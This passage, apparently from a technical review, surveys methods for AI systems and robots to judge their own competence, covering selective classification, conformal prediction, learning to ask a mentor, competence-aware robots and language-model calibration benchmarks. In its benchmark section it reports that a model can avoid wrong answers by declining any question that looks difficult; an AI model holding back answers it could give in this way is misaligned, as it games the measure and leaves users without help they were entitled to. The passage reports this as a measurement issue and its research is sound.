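El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what share of cases a classifier could answer if it had to be certain of never making an error. They assumed that the labels contain no mistakes and that the true labelling rule belongs to a known set of hypotheses. Their strategy discards every hypothesis that contradicts a training example and answers a new case only when all the remaining hypotheses give the same label. The true rule is always among the remaining hypotheses, so a unanimous answer must be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy that is certain to make no errors can answer a larger share of cases.

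With a finite set of N hypotheses and m training examples, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − (0.69 N + ln(1/δ)) / m

For 100 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, the classifier will answer at least 93% of cases, with 95% confidence. With 100 examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 28%.

When the set of hypotheses is infinite, coverage can be zero however many training examples there are. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the points lie on two facing arcs and the hypotheses are straight lines that separate them. On each arc, the lines that fit the training examples all agree only inside the polygon whose corners are the training points. The arc bulges out between those corners, so every new point falls outside the polygon and the classifier abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener chose this example to be difficult, and they also proved that coverage is good for points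 drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had used unanimity two years earlier in a setting with no distribution. An adversary picks the true rule from a known set and then picks every input. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate prediction or return "don't know". If it returns "don't know", it then observes the correct output. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below δ and the number of "don't know" replies below a fixed bound.

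Their enumeration algorithm meets this standard for any finite set of hypotheses when observations have no noise. They illustrate it with a bar where one patron is an instigator and another a peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is present without the peacemaker. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses about who plays which part. Suppose that Bob is the instigator and Ann the peacemaker:

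| Night | Patrons present | Hypotheses predicting a fight | Reply | Outcome | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 of 6 | Don't know | No fight | 4 |
| 2 | Ann, Bob | 1 of 4 | Don't know | No fight | 3 |
| 3 | Ann, Bob, Cal | 0 of 3 | No fight | No fight | 3 |
| 4 | Bob, Cal | 2 of 3 | Don't know | Fight | 2 |
| 5 | Bob | 1 of 2 | Don't know | Fight | 1 |

Each "don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the maximum number of "don't know" replies is one fewer than the number of hypotheses, or five in this example. On the third night, the algorithm gives a safe answer even though three hypotheses remain. With ten patrons, it needs at most 89 "don't know" replies, while a learner that memorised each group separately might need 1,024.

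A learner that is not allowed to guess may have to say "don't know" far more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Li and colleagues show this with rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold together. With n possible conditions, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes before it finds the rule, while one that may not guess can need a number of "don't know" replies that grows like 2<sup>n/2</sup>. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million replies. Noise further increases the number of observations needed. By their formula, a learner needs about 740 observed outcomes to estimate a single success rate, such as a system's competence at one kind of task, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

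The guarantee also fails if the true rule is missing from the set. Suppose Cal is a second instigator. All five nights in the table would have gone the same way, and the algorithm would now predict a quiet evening whenever Cal comes in alone. It would be wrong every time, and the error would never be corrected, because in this setting the algorithm receives the outcome only after replying "don't know".

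### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's confidence scores into sets of possible answers that contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses. It doesn't require the designer to write down a set of hypotheses that is sure to contain the truth, which few designers of neural networks could do.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure for a classifier:

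1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Choose an error rate α and take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

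Suppose there are nine calibration cases, with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.92, and the user wants 80% of sets to contain the right label. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth score, 0.70, and each set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. An image that the model rates 93% fox squirrel gets a set with only that label, while one rated 50% fox squirrel, 35% grey squirrel and 15% marmot gets a set with both squirrels.

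If the new case comes from the same source as the nine calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The set contains the right label whenever the new score is no higher than the eighth calibration score, which happens eight times in ten. This proof assumes nothing about the model and needs only exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the ten cases arrived carries no information. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even with a very poor model and a small sample. A bad model produces large, uninformative sets.

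Conformal researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of sets that contain the right answer, whereas in selective prediction it means the share of cases the system answers. A conformal guarantee averages over all the sets, so if a supervisor uses the sets to decide which answers to release, the released answers can be wrong more often than the guarantee suggests. Some robot planners, for example, act when the set contains one option and ask a person when it contains several. Suppose that a 90% guarantee holds exactly over 1,000 cases, and that half of the sets contain a single label. If 490 of the 500 larger sets contain the right label, only 410 of the single labels are right. A supervisor that releases the 500 single labels is then wrong on 18% of them, even though 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right label.

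This happens because the 90% is an average over all cases and over the possible calibration samples. Large sets tend to contain the right answer because they are large, and they can make up for errors among the small ones. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that the coverage rate (the share of sets that contain the right answer) may be much lower than the nominal one among the sets an analyst chooses to report. A guarantee for each individual case would solve the problem, but Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, note that no method can provide one exactly from finite data without assumptions about the distribution. Their method concentrates on cases where the classifier is confident and wrong, and it generally made the coverage rate more even across subgroups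 of images.

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) aims to guarantee that prediction sets contain the right answer at the chosen rate among the cases a selection rule picks, which is the guarantee a supervisor needs here. For a system that gives single answers, Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold already limits the error rate among released answers and seems the better tool.

### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

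A limit on the error rate offers little protection if a single error can be catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, in each of many rounds, can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has a high average payoff but only a 37% chance of getting through them all. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus its own.

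The agent never observes the payoffs and cannot experiment safely, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that if the agent does in one situation what the mentor would do in another, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, they proved that the task is impossible in general. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of queries falls to zero has a regret that approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is useless in the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and L equal to 1, at least 90% of the sections never get a query, and there the agent can only guess. Each wrong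 guess adds an average risk of only 0.0025%, because the sections are so narrow. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of getting through every round safely is about 0.001%.

The agent can succeed if we also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows and could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. Then, with Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, both the regret and the rate of queries approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and occasionally queries the mentor at random, lowering the weights of policies that would have acted differently. In other rounds it picks a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has never recommended that policy's action in a similar situation, the agent asks the mentor before acting. The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy,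 and the similarity check makes those departures less dangerous.

The convergence can be extremely slow. When one number describes each situation, halving the bound on the query rate takes about 64 times as many rounds, ignoring smaller terms in the formula. When ten numbers describe each situation, halving the bound takes about four trillion times as many rounds. These are upper limits and an agent might do much better, but a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Local generalization is also a strong assumption for such inputs, since two street scenes can look nearly identical and call for opposite actions. Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so low regret is reassuring only if the mentor is very safe.

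If inaction is safe, an agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. The 2024 paper therefore ended with the open question of whether an agent could also earn high rewards when some actions are irreversible. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed that it could, again assuming local generalization and a learnable class of policies. Without help, an agent cannot solve this problem, because if one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, it has no way to tell which is which. Some earlier theories avoided this difficulty by judging an agent only on the situations it reached, so an agent that had already ruined its prospects could still score perfectly. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows a separate path, so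 an early disaster counts against the agent in every later round.

### What someone has to know beforehand

| Method | Needed beforehand | Assumption about future cases | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | True probabilities and the cost of abstaining | The probabilities remain correct | Average cost |
| Risk-controlled threshold | Labelled sample | Same distribution as the sample | Error rate among answers given |
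| Unanimous hypotheses | Labelled sample and a set containing the true rule | Same rule (and same distribution, for coverage) | Errors, to zero |
| Knows what it knows | A set containing the true rule | Same rule, any inputs | Errors and "don't know" replies |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled sample | Exchangeable with the sample | Share of sets that miss the right answer |
| Asking a mentor | Safe mentor and a learnable class containing the mentor's policy | Advice carries over to similar situations | Added risk of catastrophe and queries |

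For most deployed systems, a labelled sample is the only item in the second column that anyone can realistically get. But the methods that need only a sample are also the ones that lose their guarantee when the cases change. A later section presents measured results that show this.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption about future cases. They let the test inputs be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who has studied the classifier, as long as the true labelling rule stays the same and belongs to a known class. They showed that the learner then needs both the option to abstain and a batch of unlabelled test cases.

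The learner needs to abstain because some test cases may be unlike anything in training. It needs to see the test cases because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it thousands of times, and since each copy looks normal on its own, the repetition shows only across the batch. Suppose the task is to learn which numbers lie in an unknown interval, and every training example lies outside it. The interval could lie in any gap between the training examples. A learner that answered only when certain would abstain in every gap, and so on almost every future case. A learner that sees the test batch can abstain only in the gaps that contain many test cases and answer "outside" in the rest, since an interval in a nearly empty gap would cause few errors.

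Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea more widely. It trains a classifier, then searches the same class for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many test cases. It rejects the test cases where the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. For intervals, with 100,000 labelled training examples and 100,000 unlabelled test cases, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the algorithm errs on at most about 9% of test cases and rejects at most about 4.5% of cases like those in training.

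The share of test cases that Rejectron rejects is at most its rejection rate on ordinary cases plus the distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.5, it might reject 54% of the test cases in the example. The 9% limit on errors is a share of all test cases, so if Rejectron answered only 46% of them, nearly a fifth of its answers could be wrong. Rejections can also be unfair. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method for tasks such as classifying faces when the training data under-represents some groups, and recommend collecting more diverse data.

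Another obstacle is that Rejectron relies on a step that can be computationally intractable, even for simple classes of rules. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that accepting or rejecting a whole batch of test cases is no easier than judging them one by one, because any efficient method for the first task yields an efficient method for the second. Without assumptions about the training data, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even when the true rule just separates two classes with a flat boundary. For such rules, Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method that avoids the difficulty by letting the learner, before it sees any test cases, ask for the labels of points it chooses.

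## Experiments with robots that judge their own competence

People can usually see when a robot fails, such as when a parcel arrives late or a safety driver grabs the steering wheel. These events give the robot evidence about its competence from outside its own reasoning, and several research groups have built robots that learn from it. Most of the experiments ran in simulation, often with software in place of the human supervisor.

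### Learning how much autonomy a supervisor will allow

In the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues, a robot can take each action at one of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What happens | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | A person performs the action | None |
| Verified | The robot asks permission first | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | The robot acts while a person watches | Override, or no response |
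| Unsupervised | The robot acts alone | None |

The robot's planner combines three models. A task model describes the possible situations, the available actions and their costs. An autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each situation. Some limits are permanent, such as a law against autonomous driving near schools, while others last only until the robot has built up a record. A feedback model predicts how the supervisor will respond at each level, how much this burdens them, and what will happen if they take over.

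For every situation, the planner chooses an action and a level together to minimise the expected total cost of finishing the task. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes a later simulation of a self-driving car, with a cost of 10 points when a person drove, 1 point for supervision and another 10 points for an override. If the chance of an override is p, supervised driving has an average human cost of 1 + 10p, which is less than 10 whenever p is below 0.9. The planner would therefore still choose supervised driving with an 80% chance of an override. A designer who finds such frequent overrides unacceptable has to assign them a higher cost.

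At first the robot does not know how its supervisor will respond, so it estimates the probabilities from the responses it gets. It has no responses for a level it has never used. Learning programs often fill such gaps by trying things at random, but that would be dangerous here, so Basich and colleagues use a method they call gated exploration. The robot may move only to a level next to one it already uses, and it must ask the supervisor before adding that level. They proved that if the supervisor would accept all the robot's starting levels, the robot never operates at a level the supervisor would refuse.

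Their main theorem is that the robot eventually uses the lowest-cost level in every situation, whatever it first assumed about the supervisor. This requires every combination of situation and action to keep recurring, and the supervisor's responses to follow fixed probabilities. There must also be a chain of acceptable levels from the robot's starting level to the best one. Suppose a supervisor would let the robot open a door alone but would never agree to watch it do so. A robot that starts by asking permission then can't reach unsupervised autonomy, because it would have to pass through supervised autonomy first.

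The theorem sets no time limit for convergence, and its "best" level depends on how the supervisor behaves. If a supervisor always approves a dangerous road crossing, the robot converges on crossing alone. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a system is only as competent as its supervisor believes. In their later work, they assume the supervisor understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting any action it cannot perform.

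### Results with simulated supervisors

The first experiments in 2020 used a simulated robot that delivered parcels on a campus. It had to cross roads and pass through coloured doors, and the meaning of the colours differed between buildings. At first, it had to ask permission or let a person act at every obstacle. Over 150 repetitions of one delivery, the levels it used changed as follows:

| Share of actions at each level | Start | Repetition 25 | Repetition 100 | Repetition 150 |
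|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The two middle levels disappeared because their drawbacks outweighed their benefits on this delivery. Once a robot can predict the supervisor's answer, asking rarely changes what it does next.

By the end, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot was using the best level in almost all the situations it could reach on its route. Across the whole campus, the share was lower, at about 90%, because the robot no longer visited most places. When the researchers varied the deliveries, the robot got close to 100% everywhere after 450 deliveries and about 375 signals.

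In a second simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. The car reached the best level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 signals, and it eventually passed the obstacle entirely unsupervised. Sixty signals may be enough to predict a simulated supervisor who follows simple rules, but they are far too few to show that the manoeuvre is safe. As the previous section explained, certifying an error rate below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

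The 2020 experiments had no competing system. In 2022, Basich and colleagues compared their planner with one that had no model of its competence and always drove under supervision. On a simplified road map of Amherst, Massachusetts, the competence-aware car had clearly lower average costs after fewer than 40 signals, while the other car needed human feedback at a constant rate over 100 trips. The competence-aware car also learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians and blocked views would have required a lot of human help.

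The researchers also varied how reliable the simulated supervisor was. Supervisors who responded correctly 80%, 90% or 100% of the time all led the car to the best level in every reachable situation, though the car needed about twice as many signals with the 80% supervisor. A supervisor who started at 60% and improved by 10 percentage points per trip did about as well as the more reliable ones.

These errors were random, so they averaged out. A real supervisor may make the same mistake every time, for example by failing to notice ice on the road. The car would then learn the mistake as the correct response, and more feedback would make it more confident. The experiments did not include a supervisor who consistently approved something dangerous.

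### Features missing from the robot's model

Even a consistent supervisor can look unreliable to a robot that perceives less than the supervisor. Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them open, and its model represents both kinds as closed doors. The supervisor approves its attempts at some doors and refuses them at others, for reasons the robot cannot represent. The theorem still holds, but the robot settles on whatever level suits the mix of doors, which is likely to involve a lot of unnecessary help.

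The method in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* treats this apparent randomness as a sign that the robot's model may be missing a feature. It assumes that the supervisor responds the same way to the same situation, apart from a little noise. When the robot has at least 30 responses to one action in one situation and still cannot predict the next with confidence, it searches the features that its sensors record but its planner does not use. It picks the feature that correlates most strongly with the responses and retrains its feedback model on three-quarters of the data with that feature added. If the new model predicts the remaining quarter sufficiently better, the robot keeps the feature. For example, the supervisor might approve half of the robot's requests to open closed doors. If adding door size shows that the supervisor always approves requests for light doors and always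 refuses those for heavy ones, the robot keeps size in its model.

In the test, the simulated delivery robot at first considered only the traffic at road crossings and whether doors were open. Its supervisor also considered visibility at the crossings, door size, and whether doors opened by pushing or pulling. The researchers included decoys, such as a building where each door's colour corresponded exactly to its size. The robot added only the features that the supervisor used. With varied deliveries, it reached the best level in nearly all situations, while the standard system improved by only a few percentage points.

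When the delivery was always the same, the standard system used the best level in fewer than 40% of the situations it visited. It trailed the improved system by more than 40 percentage points, even though it had received over 100 more signals. On this route, the improved system did not learn that visibility mattered, because it encountered only one road crossing and so lacked the variation that would have shown this.

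The method can find a feature only if the robot's sensors already record it. The features it finds explain the supervisor's behaviour and may have nothing to do with the robot's abilities. The 2022 experiments included a simulated "cautious" passenger who took control when the car tried to overtake in snow or on a rainy night. Weather had no effect on how well the simulated car drove, but the car still learned to hand over in bad weather because that was the best way to work with this passenger. This is useful for comfort and trust, but the car's choice is not an estimate of its chance of success.

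The only evidence from a real vehicle in this work comes from two safety drivers' overrides of a prototype. Basich and colleagues calculated how strongly each of 11 features in the car's model correlated with three kinds of override. Most of the correlations were weak, below 0.3 in absolute value. The paper's text gives a maximum of 0.4, but its table includes two stronger correlations for the second driver, the strongest being −0.55. The correlations also differed between the drivers, with one feature linked to slightly fewer overrides of one kind for the first driver (−0.15) and more for the second (0.26).

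Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone and that designers cannot list every relevant feature in advance. The first conclusion is plausible, though it rests on only two drivers. The second needs more evidence, because several features that each correlate weakly with overrides can predict them well together. A 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the framework to several supervisors who differ from one another, robots that cannot fully observe their situation, and supervisors who respond to what they expect the robot to do next.

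### Checking the assumptions behind a robot's algorithms

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced assumption-alignment tracking, which lets a robot judge its competence without a supervisor's opinion. Every algorithm in a robot depends on assumptions. A mapping program may assume that the camera image has little noise, a route planner may assume that obstacles stay still, and a motor controller may assume that the robot moves straight when told to. Engineers list these assumptions and write a small program, called a checker, to test each one throughout the task. When many checks fail, the robot is probably in conditions its algorithms were not designed for.

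The robot turns the checks into a forecast by comparing its current pattern of results with those from moments in past runs. The first study used the 15 most similar moments. For each, the robot had recorded how the planner's time estimate compared with the actual time.

Suppose a robot has 220 seconds to finish a task, has used 40, and expects to need another 100. Its records contain three moments equally similar to this one, after which the remaining work took 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5 times as long as planned. Applying those ratios to the 100 seconds gives total times of 160, 190 and 290 seconds. Two of the three are within the limit, so the robot estimates its chance of success at two in three. This is an estimate of competence in the ordinary sense, unlike the level of autonomy in the work of Basich and colleagues.

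Gautam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger through a maze in time. They ran 41 trials in each of four mazes, adding noise or distortion to the camera and altering the speed or direction of the wheels. The robot learned from two mazes and made predictions in the other two. In every maze, runs with more failed checks tended to take longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

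The comparison system predicted success only from the robot's average speed so far and how much of the distance it had covered. It separated successes from failures well only later in the run. The checkers gave fairly good predictions from early on, when a supervisor still has time to act on them. Using both kinds of information worked best overall.

Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, added a second simulated maze and a real robot arm. The arm had five minutes to arrange nine blocks on a table. It learned from 30 runs and predicted whether it would succeed in another 30. Each set had 10 runs under normal conditions and 20 with altered camera settings. In all three tasks, the predictions separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. They did so sooner with the arm and the first robot, whose cameras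 showed the whole scene, than in the second maze, where the robot sensed only its immediate surroundings.

The faults in these test runs were of the same kinds as those in the training runs. To test other situations, Cao and colleagues changed conditions partway through a few runs. When camera noise began after a minute, at a level the training runs had covered, the forecast based on checkers fell at once, while the one based on progress took much longer to adjust. In another run, the researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drifted at least twice as much as in any training run. The checkers detected the problem, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time. A method based on similar past cases always uses the closest ones it has, even if none is really similar. Cao and colleagues suggest adding a test of whether conditions fall within the robot's experience.

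The robot arm failed in a different way when a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects did not work properly, so the forecast based only on checkers stayed favourable. Within 30 to 40 seconds, the forecast based on progress correctly predicted failure. A progress measure can therefore catch problems that nobody thought to write a checker for, or that a faulty checker misses.

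Writing the checkers takes a lot of work. The maze robot's behaviour took about 1,100 lines of code, while its self-assessment took more than 2,700. Not all the checkers were necessary, since many checks failed together and the sensor checkers alone gave much of the benefit. Gautam and colleagues suggest that writing checkers alongside the algorithms may also improve the robot itself, much as writing tests improves ordinary software.

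### Separate ratings for separate causes of failure

A single probability does not tell a supervisor what is likely to go wrong or how to fix it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, took up the problem of more informative self-reports in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, announced in 2019. The programme sought systems that could assess their own competence and describe it in terms people understand. Israelsen and colleagues designed a framework with a similar aim, factorized machine self-confidence, which gives separate ratings for five factors:

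| Factor | What it rates |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the user | Whether the robot's goal matches what the user intended |
| Model quality | Whether its model of the world fits what it observes |
| Solver quality | Whether its planning method finds good enough plans |
| Outcome assessment | Whether its plan is likely to meet the user's standard |
| Past experience | How well similar tasks have gone before |

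The ratings can move in different directions. On its first delivery, the driverless doughnut truck from the first section might understand its instructions perfectly but have a low rating for past experience. A more detailed model of the truck's movements would raise its model quality, but the planner might then need more computing time to find a good route, so solver quality could fall unless the designer allows that extra time.

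The outcome assessment compares the results the robot expects with a standard set by the user. A planner scores each plan, but the score is usually an average. Suppose one route always takes 60 minutes, and another takes 30 minutes half the time and 90 minutes the other half. Both average 60 minutes, but if the customer needs the doughnuts within 70 minutes, the first route is always on time and the second is late half the time. Israelsen and colleagues therefore judge the full range of outcomes with a separate measure they call a meta-utility. The user can change the standard without redesigning the planner, and two users with different standards can get different ratings for the same plan.

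Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for calculating only two of the ratings, solver quality and outcome assessment. They treat calculating the other three, and validating such ratings on real systems, as remaining challenges. This gap matters because the outcome assessment depends on the robot's own model of the world. If that model omits a motorcycle gang now waiting on a road, every simulated delivery along that road will look safe. The model quality rating is supposed to reveal such errors, but it is one of the three that still need a practical method.

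### Language-model planners that ask for help

Basich and colleagues call their competence-aware system an introspective planning model because the planner reasons with a model of its own competence. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) use the phrase "introspective planning" differently in *Introspective Planning*. Their robot's actions are planned by a language model, which introspects by writing out whether an instruction is ambiguous or unsafe before it chooses what to do.

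The experiments built on KnowNo, a system that Ren and colleagues published in 2023. KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. A language model proposes several actions and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction then sets a probability threshold using a sample of tasks with known answers. The robot carries out an action if it is the only one that passes the threshold, and asks the user to choose if several pass.

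Suppose a user asks for "that soda" and the language model gives Coke a probability of 0.50, Sprite 0.40 and an apple 0.10. With a threshold of 0.15, the robot asks whether the user wants the Coke or the Sprite. With a threshold of 0.08, it also offers the apple. The conformal guarantee would hold in both cases, since it only requires the list of options to include what the user wants at the chosen rate. A planner that is bad at judging ambiguity can therefore meet the guarantee by asking too many questions.

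Liang and colleagues tried to improve the probabilities before applying the threshold. For each of 400 training tasks, people supplied the correct options, and the language model explained why they were correct. When a new instruction arrives, the system finds the three most similar training tasks and puts their explanations in the prompt, and the language model reasons about the new task in the same way. The human answers seem to matter, because two earlier methods that retrieved examples of reasoning the language model had written without being given the right answers did little better than simpler prompts. About 100 examples were enough for satisfactory results.

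The main test used household tasks with added safety problems, such as choosing a bowl to heat in a microwave. Liang and colleagues ran KnowNo themselves for the comparison and used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, for every method. The two conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%.

| Result | KnowNo | Introspective planning with conformal prediction | Introspective planning, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
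| Options include what the user wants | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asks for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asks needlessly, when the task is clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Is wrong, when it does not ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Settles on an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The added reasoning greatly reduced needless questions, but with conformal prediction it did not reduce the rate of unsafe actions. The rates were 1.0% and 1.5%, or two and three of the 200 test tasks, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The options the robot was considering included an unsafe one in 3% of tasks, compared with 7% for KnowNo.

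A robot's errors matter most to a supervisor when it acts without asking for help, because nobody gets a chance to correct them. KnowNo came very close to its overall target of 85%, but it was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it was certain enough to act without asking. As the previous section explained, a conformal guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so a supervisor who expected 85% of these actions to be correct would trust the robot far too much.

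The best results came from dropping conformal prediction and having the language model list the valid options directly. Its list matched the correct set exactly in 93% of tasks, compared with 58% for introspective planning with conformal prediction and 37.5% for KnowNo. But this version has no guarantee, so the only evidence that it is reliable is its good record on 200 tasks. One cause of the gap may be that the conformal method assumes only one option is right, which is false when a user would be happy with either of two sodas. Liang and colleagues tried a version that allows several right answers, but it included too many options to be useful.

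Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current models would make the same mistakes. The gap between the overall target and the error rate among unprompted actions is a more lasting concern, because it results from what the guarantee covers.

### What the user wants and what the robot can do

A robot may be unsure which bowl the user means, or whether it can lift the bowl without dropping it. The user can answer the first question with one word but may not know the answer to the second. If the robot is unsure whether it can lift the bowl, it needs someone to watch, take over or give it an easier task.

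In the test above, KnowNo and introspective planning address the first kind of uncertainty, along with common-sense knowledge about safety. A test task counts as a success if the robot's options include what the user wants, whether or not a robot could carry it out. Suppose the options include the right action 87.5% of the time, the user always picks correctly when asked, and the robot's arm completes 80% of the actions it attempts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the user gets the desired result 70% of the time. Better calibration about the user's wishes would not reveal how often the arm fails. Liang and colleagues warn that their method cannot tell different types of uncertainty apart, so using it in safety-critical systems could lead to unsafe behaviour.

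Assumption-alignment tracking deals with the second kind. It takes the task as given and predicts whether the robot will finish it in time. Competence-aware systems combine the two, since a supervisor may refuse permission either because the robot would fail or because the supervisor dislikes the plan. That is enough to choose a level of autonomy, but an engineer can't tell from a refusal alone whether to improve the robot's hardware or its understanding of the user. The framework of Israelsen and colleagues separates these causes most clearly, but they have not fully worked out some of its ratings, including the one for alignment with the user.

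A robot that combined these approaches, recording both its supervisor's responses and the results of its actions, could find cases where the supervisor keeps approving actions that fail or overriding actions that work. In the experiments by Basich and colleagues, the robot learned only from the supervisor's responses. Gautam and Cao's robots learned from results but had no supervisor.

All these methods are easiest to apply when engineers can describe the task in advance. Competence-aware systems need a list of situations and actions, and assumption tracking needs a list of assumptions and a clear standard of success. A language-model planner can propose its own options, but its conformal guarantee covers only tasks like those in its calibration sample. When an assistant is asked to repair a large program, the steps and possible failures may be unclear at the start, so it would have to estimate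 its chance of success without most of the information that engineers gave these robots.

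## Tests of whether language models know what they know

Most of the evidence on whether language models can judge their competence comes from testing them on answering questions, a much simpler task than repairing a large program. Each question is short and has an answer key, so researchers can grade thousands of attempts and compare the results with the model's confidence.

### Results for the models of autumn 2026

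Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and scores zero when it declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argued for this scoring in *AA-Omniscience* because a count of right answers does not show whether a model declines when it does not know the answer.

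Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, at 68%. Its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly answered. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, as in the first section's hand-over example, Gemini would score about 18 points per hundred questions and Claude Fable 5.1 would score −130. Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini only if a wrong answer lost less than about half a point.

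Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right, the lowest rate of any model. But it was not among the top three overall, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A model can avoid wrong answers by declining any question that looks difficult, and the benchmark does not measure how many of the declined questions the model could have answered.

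Even so, models have improved a lot. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored slightly above zero. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 54 probably understates the progress.

A legal test gave a worse result. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 items that asked it to pick the right holding (the legal rule a court's decision establishes) and state its confidence. On items with no correct option, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two "decision models" on the same items. Its stated confidence was still somewhat informative, since discarding every answer below 90% removed many of the wrong picks.

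### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and introduced two measures of a model's confidence, one for use before it answers a question and one for use afterward.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. To measure it, researchers show the model a question and the answer it gave, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability that the model's next word will be "A". This requires no extra training, but it worked well only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more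 likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed an answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the target for that question was two-thirds. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict these targets from the question alone.

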